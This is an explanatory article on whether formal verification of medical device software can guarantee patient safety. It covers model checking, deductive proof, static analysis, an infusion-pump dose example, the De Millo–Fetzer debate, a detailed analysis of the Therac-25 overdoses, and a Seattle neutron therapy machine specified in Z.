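# Formal verification of medical device software, and whether proof can guarantee patient safety

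## What a proof about device software says, and what patient safety asks

Formal verification uses mathematics, usually with a computer's help, to show that a program or design meets a written specification for every input the specification allows. Engineers apply it to systems whose failure can kill people, such as driverless trains, flight controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Since the 1990s, researchers have also applied it to software-driven medical devices, including infusion pumps (which push drugs into a patient at a set rate), pacemakers, insulin pumps and radiotherapy machines.

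Software in medical devices has hurt and killed people, most famously in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose programming errors contributed to massive overdoses in the 1980s. Testing can show that a device behaved well in the cases someone tried, but a proof also covers cases nobody thought of, which matters a great deal for a machine that may run inside a patient for months. However, the proof is only about the program, and patients are harmed by drugs, beams and currents. What reaches the patient, and what it does to them, also depends on the pump motor, the tubing, the contents of the drug bag, what the nurse types and the patient's own body. Whether a proof can guarantee safety depends on what one may assume about all of these.

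### Testing and proof

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what happens with what should happen. A pump routine that reads two 16-bit numbers, say a dose and a concentration, has about 4.3 billion possible input pairs, which a laboratory could test in full given enough time. A third 16-bit number raises the count above 280 trillion. Timing adds more cases, since a nurse may press a key at the instant an alarm starts, or a counter may overflow only after weeks of running. Testers therefore run only a sample of the possible cases. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, likened this to checking a theorem by substituting numbers into it, and called the practice a mathematical disgrace.

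Makers of medical devices also rely mostly on sampling. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* that under IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, the evidence at every step comes from running the software and watching it. Several of them work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, and their paper is partly a pitch. But they are right that such evidence covers only the situations engineers thought to create.

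Testing, though, can find faults that a proof about a program's text cannot. The tester runs the finished software on the real processor, motor and sensor, and can by chance expose a fault that depends on an assumption nobody knew they were making.

### Three methods and what each takes on trust

Model checking starts from a simplified model of the system, which engineers write as a set of states and the moves between them, and from a property such as "the pump never runs while the door is open". The tool checks the property in every state reachable from the starting state. It either confirms that the property holds throughout the model or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step trace from the start to the violation. The method suits systems in which several things happen at once, because the tool tries every possible order of events. Malhotra and colleagues cite the NASA probe Deep Space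 1. Before launch, formal analysis of its control software found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed, and a fault of the same kind later suspended the probe's operations in flight. The number of states limits the method. One more byte of memory can multiply it by 256, so engineers model time in coarser steps and leave out most of the data. The result then applies to the code only as far as the model matches it. If the code handles a key press in a way the model omits, the check does not cover it.

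Deductive verification can work directly on a program's source code. The engineer writes a contract for each routine, stating what the caller must ensure and what the routine will then do. For each loop, the engineer writes an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. A tool turns the code and these statements into logical formulas. Each formula then goes to a solver, which settles it automatically, or to a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof that someone supplies. *Program Verification*, a text from the University of Texas, shows this on a program that computes N0!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N0. The program sets A to 1 and N to N0. While N is not zero, it multiplies A by N and then lowers N by one. A suitable invariant is A × N! = N0!. It is true at the start because 1 × N0! = N0!. Each pass preserves it because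 A × N! = (A × N) × (N − 1)!. When N reaches zero, N! is 1, so A equals N0!.

Those few lines of algebra cover every starting value at once, provided the program stops. A program that started at −1 would count down forever, so the contract must require a starting value of zero or more. The algebra also assumes that integers can be any size, but 13! is 6,227,020,800, which is too big for a 32-bit register. A verifier will catch this only if it models machine arithmetic. Otherwise it will certify a program that prints a wrong answer for 13. Even with a good verifier, the theorem proves only what the contract states, and it depends on the correctness of the verifier, the processor and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

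Sound static analysis requires the least work from the engineer because its only input is the source code. The tool steps through the program with ranges in place of values. Suppose a typed concentration can lie anywhere from 0 to 50 mg/mL and the next line divides by it. The range includes zero, so the tool reports a possible division by zero until the programmer adds a check that rejects zero. The tool always errs toward ranges that are too wide, so it raises false alarms but misses no fault of the kinds it covers, which is what "sound" means here. The result is a guarantee that no run will overflow, divide by zero or read outside an array. Malhotra and colleagues report that Airbus flight-control software for the A340 and A380 has this guarantee, even for its floating-point calculations. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the results are correct, so a pump that delivers ten times the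 intended dose can still pass the analysis.

Every proof about software relies on things it does not cover, such as the compiler, the operating system, the chip or the proof tool itself. Verification engineers call these the trusted base, and verified programs have failed because of faults in it. Engineers can list what is in the trusted base and shorten that list, but it is much harder to list everything they must trust about a hospital ward.

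### From the program to the patient

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a way to relate that longer list to the program. They worked in requirements engineering, the study of what a system must achieve and how to state it. They divide the world into the machine, which is the computer and its software, and the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. Zave sums up their main paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by saying that only the environment matters for requirements.

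The scheme needs three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, distinguishes by grammatical mood. A requirement (R) expresses a wish about the environment. A domain assumption (K in Zave and Jackson's notation) states a fact about the environment that holds whatever the machine does. A specification (S) is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly.

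Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. This cannot serve as the software's specification because the software cannot detect entries. It can only detect when a coin drops or a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway point, and lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile make it possible to derive a specification. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes, and a locked barrier prevents pushes. Software that locks the barrier whenever pushes have caught up with coins therefore meets the requirement. But if a teenager vaults the barrier, an entry occurs without a push, and entries can exceed payments even though the software works as specified.

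Zave and Jackson write the general relation as K, S ⊢ R, where ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses E in place of K and insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. Any fact about the world that the argument needs must therefore be stated in K, where people can see it. He also warns that K must describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, and that human habits change in ways that are hard to predict. For example, a nurse who has learned that the pump refuses large doses may check the arithmetic less. His second warning is that, because the environment is informal, any general statement about it is open to an unlimited number of exceptions.

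The methods described above establish that a medical device's program meets S. A proof tool can also check that R follows from K and S, if someone has written all three in logic. No tool can establish that K is true. That takes pharmacology, bench measurements of the pump, and knowledge of how nurses work at night. Nor can a tool establish that R is the right requirement for a particular patient, which is a clinical judgement.

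### A pump that never breaks its limit

Suppose an infusion pump delivers a strong painkiller, and the safety requirement is that the patient receives no more than 2 mg per hour. The amount of drug delivered per hour is the flow (mL per hour) times the concentration (mg per mL). The software controls the flow, but no sensor measures the drug in the bag, so the software relies on the concentration the nurse types. The programmers therefore specify that commanded flow times typed concentration never exceeds 2 mg per hour. They prove deductively that this holds for every input, accounting for overflow and rounding.

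To get from there to R, they need at least two domain assumptions: that the motor delivers the commanded flow, and that the typed concentration matches the concentration in the bag. Given both, the drug delivered per hour equals the commanded flow times the typed concentration. That product is at most 2 mg, so R follows.

Now suppose the nurse types 1 mg/mL but hangs a bag of 10 mg/mL. The software divides 2 by 1 and allows up to 2 mL/h. At that rate the patient receives 2 × 10 = 20 mg per hour, ten times the limit, and passes the intended hourly maximum after six minutes. Every theorem still holds, since the commanded flow times the typed concentration is exactly 2 mg per hour. Testing would not have caught the error either, because a tester who enters 1 mg/mL expects 2 mL/h and gets it. In general, the overdose factor is the true concentration divided by the typed one. The opposite error,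 typing 10 for a bag of 1, gives the patient a tenth of the dose and leaves them in pain.

A designer could weaken the assumption. If the hospital stocks nothing stronger than 10 mg/mL, the software could cap the flow at 0.2 mL/h whatever anyone types, and the proof would then need to assume only that stock limit. But every patient on a 1 mg/mL bag would get at most 0.2 mg/h. A barcode reader is a better idea. It removes the need to type the concentration correctly, but the label must be correct and the nurse must have scanned the bag that is actually in use.

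This is an ordinary failure. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, discuss pumps for patient-controlled analgesia, where the patient presses a button for a dose and the pump enforces a programmed maximum. They write that patients still receive overdoses when someone loads the wrong concentration, misprograms the pump or overestimates the highest dose the patient can take, or when a visitor presses the button for the patient. Loading the wrong concentration and having a visitor press the button each break a domain assumption. Overestimating the patient's tolerance is a different kind of error, because the limit itself is wrong and the pump does harm by enforcing it correctly.

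### Verified, validated, certified, safe

These words mean very different things, as the pump shows, though manufacturers and journalists use them almost interchangeably. The pump is verified if someone has proved that its software meets the specification. But device engineers also call a product verified when it has passed its tests, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

Validation checks whether the device does what patients and clinicians need, and a pump can fail it even if every proof about its software succeeds. It concerns the assumptions about the world around the device (K) and the requirements (R), and it depends on observing people. For example, a team might watch forty nurses set up the pump and count how many type the wrong concentration.

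A device is certified when an authority has examined evidence and accepted it, so the certificate's worth depends on which evidence the authority examined. Lee and colleagues cite a US National Academies report that called for explicit claims, evidence and expertise behind such decisions. One way to supply them is an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is adequately safe. In the United States, by contrast, a device can be cleared if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

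Safety depends on what happens to patients in use and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A pump with unproved software may well be safer than the verified pump above if it has a mechanical valve that cannot pass more than a harmless flow. Such a valve is an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, made the same distinction between correctness and safety. They imagined a programmer who feeds a program into a verifying machine and gets back the message "VERIFIED". They wrote that the programmer now has a formally correct program but still has no idea how reliable or safe it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond them.

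### The dispute over what proofs can show

That passage comes from the paper that began a long dispute. In it, the computer scientists Richard De Millo of Georgia Tech and Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis of Yale argued that program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it. Errors are found the same way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years until another mathematician found the flaw. They argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program for pleasure, so no community would vet it. They also doubted that proofs of small algorithms would add up to proofs of real systems, or that a verification would still hold after a single line of the program changed.

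Many of these predictions have proved wrong. They wrote that the message would never read "VERIFIED", but it has many times. Driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro have run since October 1998 on software whose logic engineers proved before anyone wrote the code, and the developers report no faults since, according to Malhotra and colleagues. A British-built system that advises helicopter crews on landing on warships came with about 9,000 proofs on its code, which a machine checked so that nobody had to read them. Teams that change a verified program now redo only the proofs that the change breaks. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, grant that proof is a social activity and see no conflict between that and formal verification. Even Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, considered whether the paper went too far, after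 a colleague of the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis objected to its place in a book of classic papers.

Two of their points have held up better, and both bear on medical devices. The first is that a requirement is informal and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other must include an informal step, which proof cannot remove. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this is the step at which someone writes down K and R. The second is what De Millo and colleagues call the Titanic effect, in which people who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. They quote designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. Lee and colleagues note that device makers now use software for many functions that used to be hardware, including safety interlocks, but a proof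 would be a poor reason to remove a hardware safeguard such as the valve.

Brian Cantwell Smith described the informal-step problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), which he prepared for a 1985 congress of physicians against nuclear war. The paper opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack because its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. Smith argues that the alarm would have sounded even if engineers had proved the warning program correct, because the proof would have compared the program with a model of the sky that did not include the moon.

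Smith argued that every program works through a model of its subject, and that every model must leave things out to be useful. In his example, a designer of software for drug therapy must choose whether to treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight, to body surface area, or to some function of weight, age and sex. But the machine injects a real drug into a real body, where everything the model left out is still present. A proof of correctness relates a program to a specification, and both rest on the same model. The proof doesn't address how the model relates to the world, and Smith held that nobody had a theory of that relation. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

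He also shows how hard it is to specify even a simple intention, such as factoring a number. If the specification requires only that a program take a number C and return A and B with A × B = C, a program proved correct may return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the specification also forbids 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Both results are useless, even though the proofs are sound.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that deduction can apply to algorithms, because they are logical structures, but can never give certainty about a program running on a computer, because that is a causal process in the physical world. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer was disputing the claim by C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, that all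 the consequences of executing a program can in principle be worked out from its text by deduction alone.

The journal received many angry letters. In one, *Editorial Process Verification*, critics charged that Fetzer had misrepresented verification, which never aimed at an absolute guarantee. McCarthy replied with an essay whose title reversed Fetzer's. The calmest response was *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise (1989). Barwise observed that all applied mathematics is conditional, because a theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. Engineers accept this when they design bridges. Barwise called confusing a model with the thing it represents the Fallacy of Identification, and defenders of verification sometimes committed it. But if Fetzer's reasoning ruled out verification,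 it would also rule out the rest of applied mathematics.

Barwise added that models of computers are better than most, because people build the computers and know how they work. This is a good reason to worry less about Fetzer's gap, between a program's text and its execution on a chip, than about Smith's. Chip makers spend heavily to make silicon behave like its logical description, but nobody makes patients behave like the models of them.

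Smith himself conceded much of what defenders of proof now claim. He wrote that trying to prove a program forces people to spell out the model on which the program and its specification rest, and that many bugs come to light on the way. In the modern version of this case, Malhotra and colleagues argue that a proof removes whole classes of fault. After a sound static analysis, no array overruns remain, and after a successful model check, the model has no deadlocks. The remaining uncertainty lies in properties that nobody stated, assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and the argument that connects a model to its code. Once an assumption is identified, a manufacturer can put it in the risk file, debate it, or use a monitor to detect when it fails in service.

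A proof about device software holds only under the assumptions somebody names, and an assumption that matters to safety can go unnamed. In 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported the rising moon as a missile attack because its designers had not accounted for the moon. Whether a proof exposes such a gap depends on the property being proved. To prove that no more than 2 mg of a drug per hour reaches the patient, a team must write down the assumption that the concentration typed into the pump equals the concentration in the bag, and a nurse in the room would probably object to it. A team that proves only that commanded flow times typed concentration stays under 2 mg per hour never has to consider what is in the bag.

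## Therac-25: would a proof have prevented the overdoses?

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. AECL installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Most of what is known about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

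To make X-rays, the machine fires electrons at a target. A cone-shaped filter called the flattener evens out the X-rays but absorbs so much of them that the electron beam must be about 100 times stronger than in an electron treatment. For an electron treatment, the target and flattener move out of the way and magnets spread the weaker beam. This equipment sits on a turntable, which has a third position with a mirror and a light for aiming, where the machine should never fire. If the accelerator fires at X-ray strength without the flattener in place, a raw beam hits the patient. Older machines had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

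### Six overdoses

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a single radiotherapy treatment typically delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
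| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but less than in 1987 | Survived with scarring after surgery | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months, largely paralysed | Missed edit |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Died after three weeks | Missed edit |
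| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | Counter overflow |

AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later thought that the software fault behind the 1987 overdose had probably also caused the Hamilton one. Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can now determine what caused the first three overdoses. We can therefore judge whether a proof would have helped only for the last three.

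### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the rest of the form. The screen showed "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to start. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads but received roughly 90 to 140 times that in less than a second.

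The machine's software ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. The keyboard task stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One task read the low byte and moved the turntable to match. A data-entry routine read the high byte, looked up the beam settings for that choice, and then set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. For each magnet it called a delay routine, which was also supposed to check for edits so that the data-entry routine could start again with the new values. But the delay routine checked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so later runs did not detect edits.

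The operator made her correction within those eight seconds. The turntable task read the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam settings stayed at X-ray strength. The program did not check that the two agreed. It also moved on too early, because it treated data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom of the form, even if the operator had since moved it back up. This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of the tasks. AECL's repair cleared the flag only after the last magnet was set, and added a variable to show when the cursor was away from the bottom line.

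The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly. After the second Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with the operator until he could produce the error at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. AECL's quality assurance manager had told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then conceded under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote afterwards that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a short time.

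### A counter at Yakima

On 17 January 1987, an operator at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital moved the turntable to the mirror position to check a patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command that should have returned it to the X-ray position. The machine fired with the mirror still in the beam. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads in total.

Leveson and Turner trace this to a variable called Class3. While the machine waits for the operator to finish, a setup routine runs several hundred times and adds one to Class3 on each pass. If Class3 is not zero, a separate task checks the turntable and blocks the beam when the position is wrong. Adding one was presumably meant to keep Class3 above zero, but the variable was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it wrapped round to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command when Class3 was zero, so the task skipped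 the check.

If the command comes at a random moment, the chance of triggering the fault is about 1 in 256, so a tester who tried it a hundred times would still have about a two in three chance of missing it. Sound static analysis would suit this fault well. A tool that could read the machine's assembly code would report that adding one to this byte can overflow, and its user would not need to know how the turntable worked. The programmer would still have had to take the warning seriously, since many counters wrap round harmlessly. AECL made a simple repair by having the routine set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass.

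### What a model checker finds, and when

A model checker has no need of a fast typist, because the orders of events it tries include the one where the edit falls after the delay routine's first run and before its last. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, state the property to check as

G(XFIRED → FLATMODE)

XFIRED is true when the machine has just fired an X-ray beam, and FLATMODE is true when the turntable has the flattener in place. The arrow means "if the first, then the second", and G means this holds at every moment of every run.

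One formal model represents the Therac-25 as three small state machines, for the terminal, the beam and the turntable, and also includes the nurse. The nurse types "x" or "e", presses enter, waits for "beam ready" and presses "b", and never corrects a typing mistake. With this nurse, the model checker finds that the Therac-25 satisfies the property being checked. The proof succeeds even though this design killed people, because the proof relies on a false domain assumption about how nurses type.

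Meira-Góes and colleagues then ask how far the nurse can depart from the script before the property fails. They add extra moves to the nurse's model and compute the largest sets of moves the machine tolerates. The Therac-25 tolerates repeated presses of enter. The property can fail if the nurse selects electron mode, presses the up arrow and changes to X-ray, because the nurse can then fire before the flattener has rotated into place. The failure disappears when the researchers change the terminal to ignore all keys until the turntable has stopped.

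Most conceivable departures make no physical sense, and checking them all takes a long time. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) reused the model and asked language models to pick out the realistic departures. Of 64 possible moves, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed nine, six of which the researchers judged feasible. The machine tolerated seven of the nine, but choosing the mode a second time was again unsafe. The guarantee covers only the proposed moves, so any slip the language model misses goes unchecked.

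Both studies started from a known accident, and their model is much simpler than the real program. In the model, the operator changes the mode from electron to X-ray, the reverse of the edit at Tyler, and there are no magnets, flags or byte counters. The model shows that the method finds this kind of hazard once the operator is allowed to make edits, but not that an engineer in 1983 would have found the actual faults, which depended on details that a modeller might well have simplified away. The Tyler flag failed only because there were several magnets. In a model with one magnet, the flag would stay set for the whole delay and the edit would register. A modeller who represented Class3 as a yes-or-no value, which is how the program used it, would have verified a design that the code did not implement.

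### Would anyone have written the right property?

The hazard was already known. Leveson and Turner call a beam without its flattener the basic hazard of dual-mode machines, and the industry had built interlocks against it for years. An engineer asked for one safety property of the Therac-25 would probably have named protection against this hazard.

The safety property is hard to word correctly. When the beam fired at Tyler, the screen and the stored mode both showed electron, and the turntable was correctly in the electron position. A property requiring the flattener to be in place whenever the selected mode is X-ray would have held, because the selected mode was not X-ray. Strictly speaking, no X-ray beam fired either, since the target was out of the way. The property has to refer to the strength of the beam that the accelerator is set to produce. It also has to cover all three turntable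 positions, but the 2023 model has only two and omits the mirror position, where the turntable was when the Yakima patient was injured.

Another property, that the beam fires only with the values shown on the screen, would have exposed the Tyler fault without any physics. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013), a formal analysis of how operators and automated machines interact, describes the flaw in similar terms. The operator could change the treatment values and fire without the machine processing the new ones, and had no way of knowing this. The property would not have caught the Yakima fault, where the screen and the beam settings agreed but the turntable was in the wrong position.

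AECL also lacked what it needed for a proof. One person had written the program in assembly language over several years, starting from code for an older machine, the Therac-6. A proof checks a program against a specification, and in 1986 an FDA reviewer complained of an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications.

AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, which starts from a hazard and branches back through the events that could cause it, each with a probability. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as alpha particles. The tree gives a probability of 10<sup>-11</sup> for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> for the computer selecting the wrong mode. The report justifies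 neither number. If 10<sup>-11</sup> is the chance per treatment, the computer would select the wrong energy once in 100 billion treatments. The Tyler machine had treated a little over 500 patients when it first fired at the wrong strength, and it did so again three weeks later.

AECL's engineers had written down almost the right hazard. They then treated it as a random hardware failure, although a race condition happens every time the same events occur in the same order. Proving this hazard impossible would have required reading the code that set the energy. A later safety analysis, required by the FDA, gave every software event the same "generic" failure rate. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection found no improper path through the functions that spread the beam and select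 its energy, but the code was too complex for the consultant to vouch for them, and AECL added interlocks independent of the computer.

### What the proof would have left alone

A proof that the beam setting always matches the turntable position would have prevented the Tyler overdoses, so the later failures in that treatment room would not have mattered. But such a proof would not have covered much of what went wrong, and those problems also affected the patients whose overdoses remain unexplained.

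The machine measured dose with ion chambers, which register the charge that radiation produces in them. The raw beam was so intense that the chambers saturated, and the console showed that only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested had been delivered. Suppose the software had been proved to stop the beam once the chambers registered the prescribed dose. It would still have overdosed the patient, because that rule assumes that the reading rises with the dose. At Yakima, the mirror position had no ion chamber, and the console displayed no dose. The shutdown rule was also too slow. The software cut the beam only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. A patient could receive the whole overdose in that time, and proving that the software followed the rule would not have prevented such an overdose.

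When the machine paused a treatment, the operator could resume it up to five times by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed. At Tyler the operator pressed it while the first patient was trying to get off the table, and the beam hit him again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. At Yakima in 1987 one press roughly doubled the dose. Operators had good reason to think a pause was harmless. At one clinic the machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. In November 1985 Canada's radiation protection bureau told AECL to make these malfunctions stop the treatment completely. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

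The Tyler console displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine explained as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. According to *Medical Devices*, a later account of the accidents, the company had expected to use such messages only during its own development work.

AECL also repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. When the physicist at Marietta asked in 1985 whether the beam could fire without being spread, the company's engineers said no. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that its machine could not have caused the patient's injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it knew about Hamilton. After the first Tyler overdose, its engineers spent a day testing and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and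 the second man received his overdose four days later. The Yakima staff had believed AECL partly because it claimed, after changing the switches at Hamilton, that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A certificate of verification could easily have reassured a hospital physicist in the same way, and would have been harder to dispute.

### The Therac-20's blown fuses

AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software fault. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, looked for it there. The centre's Therac-20 had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers since it arrived, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then not at all for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the form triggered the same bug as at Tyler. But the Therac-20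 had separate circuits that monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on, so the bug blew fuses without hurting anyone.

An interlock, unlike a software proof, protects patients whether the cause is a race condition, a counter overflow or a broken wire. After the Hamilton accident, AECL found that a single open circuit in the turntable's position switches could make the computer register the wrong position. If that caused the accident, a proof of the software would not have helped, because it would have assumed that the switches worked correctly. An independent position sensor would have helped whatever the cause. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended one in September 1985, but AECL did not install it at the time. Meira-Góes and colleagues rate their repaired Therac-25 as equal to the Therac-20, but only in protecting against operator mistakes. In their model, the switches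 never fail and the software has no other bugs.

Interlocks can also hide faults. Because the Therac-20 never injured anyone, its users put up with blown fuses without finding the cause, and AECL reused some of its routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the protective circuits. A proof attempt on the Therac-20 might have exposed the bug before it reached the newer machine.

Leveson and Turner argue that fixing particular bugs does not make a system safe. "There is always another software bug," they write, and the history of the Therac-25 supports them. While AECL was still negotiating its repairs after the Tyler accidents, a counter bug at Yakima injured a sixth patient. The FDA then learned that some editing keys could start the beam, and that the software could replace a low prescribed dose with a value from a default table without telling the operator. In February 1987 the FDA had AECL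 advise clinics to stop routine use and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan also included a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026) reports that manufacturers made beam monitoring independent of the user interface on later accelerators.

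The argument against chasing bugs applies less to proof than to debugging. A proof that the beam never fires at X-ray strength without the flattener would have ruled out the Tyler fault, the Yakima fault and every undiscovered software fault with the same result. Leveson and Turner recommend formal analysis of software along with extensive testing. But they reject giving software sole responsibility for safety, however good it is, since engineers would never let the failure of a single hardware part kill a patient. The designers of a neutron therapy machine in Seattle wrote a formal specification and also kept a relay interlock.

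Leveson returned to the accidents in *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), where she argued that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that standards for critical software are wrong to concentrate on whether code meets its requirements. She bases this on thirty years of investigating accidents and reading accident reports, but gives no count. On her view the Therac-25 is unusual, because its known faults were coding errors that broke a rule any accelerator engineer could have stated. That makes it a more favourable case for proof than most device accidents.

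## A neutron therapy machine with a formal specification

The Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle has treated cancer patients since 1984. In the 1990s its staff wrote a formal specification for new control software. In *A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (2001), Jacky, Risler and colleagues wrote that they believed this was the first use of formal methods in radiotherapy. The hospital has since replaced that software. In 2016 its engineers and a group of computer scientists at the university published a machine-checked argument that covers the system from its position sensors to the relays that cut its beam.

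A cyclotron fires protons at a beryllium target, which releases neutrons. The neutrons can destroy some tumours that resist X-rays, especially in the salivary glands. Forty steel leaves shape the beam, filters adjust its intensity, and a gantry turns it to any angle around the patient. The patient lies on a couch that moves in five ways. A prescription usually includes several beams, each with about fifty settings.

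The machine has no counterpart to the Therac-25's unfiltered beam. It produces one kind of radiation at one energy, and its physical design limits the dose to medically reasonable values whatever the software does. The remaining danger is a beam with the wrong shape, angle or dose for the patient. In *Experience with Z*, Jacky, Unger and colleagues (1996) estimated that errors with the filters, which therapists can hardly see, could contribute to a dose up to three times too large or too small.

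### The design in Z

The manufacturer's Fortran program ran the machine until July 1999. The manufacturer had spent several months at the hospital correcting it before the first treatment, and the hospital had no detailed specification of it. Jonathan Jacky of the radiation oncology department learned Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to specify the replacement. He wrote the specification and the program with one colleague at a time. The project had no separate quality assurance group, and no certifying body oversaw it.

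The design grew out of one condition, which Jacky and Patrick, in *Modelling, Checking and Implementing a Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, write as

BeamOn ⇒ SafeTreatment

The arrow means "implies". SafeTreatment is true when the measured settings are physically safe and match a set of settings from the stored prescriptions.

The full specification has 2,103 lines of Z and describes the machine with 410 variables. Some of its formulas are invariants, which must hold at all times, such as the rule that every leaf is within tolerance whenever the beam is on. Others describe 105 transitions, the steps by which the program can change the variables, for example when a therapist presses a key. Jacky explains in *Formal Safety Analysis of the Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that a safety analysis needs both because a program's code determines which states it can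 reach but does not show which of those states are safe.

The proof works like the one for a loop, with the 105 transitions in place of the loop's passes. If the invariants hold at the start and every transition preserves them, every state the design can reach is safe. Jacky and his colleagues did the proof by hand, mostly by reading the formulas, because no checker of the time could handle so much structured numerical data. Jacky called the work tedious and fallible.

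They tried a model checker on a small part of the design, the 13 transitions that handle messages to and from the controller for the couch and gantry. Drawing up a table of these transitions by hand had already exposed three mistakes, including a forgotten operation for restarting a timer. When they put the mistakes back one at a time, the checker found a deadlock in each version, but it found nothing new in the corrected design.

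The finished program had 15,786 lines of C, and the proof covered the design but not the C code. Testing found 213 coding errors during development and 13 more in the completed program, none of which could have been caught by analyzing the design. The team formally derived only about one page of code, after a version written by intuition had grown too complicated to trust. The derivation exposed an error in that earlier version.

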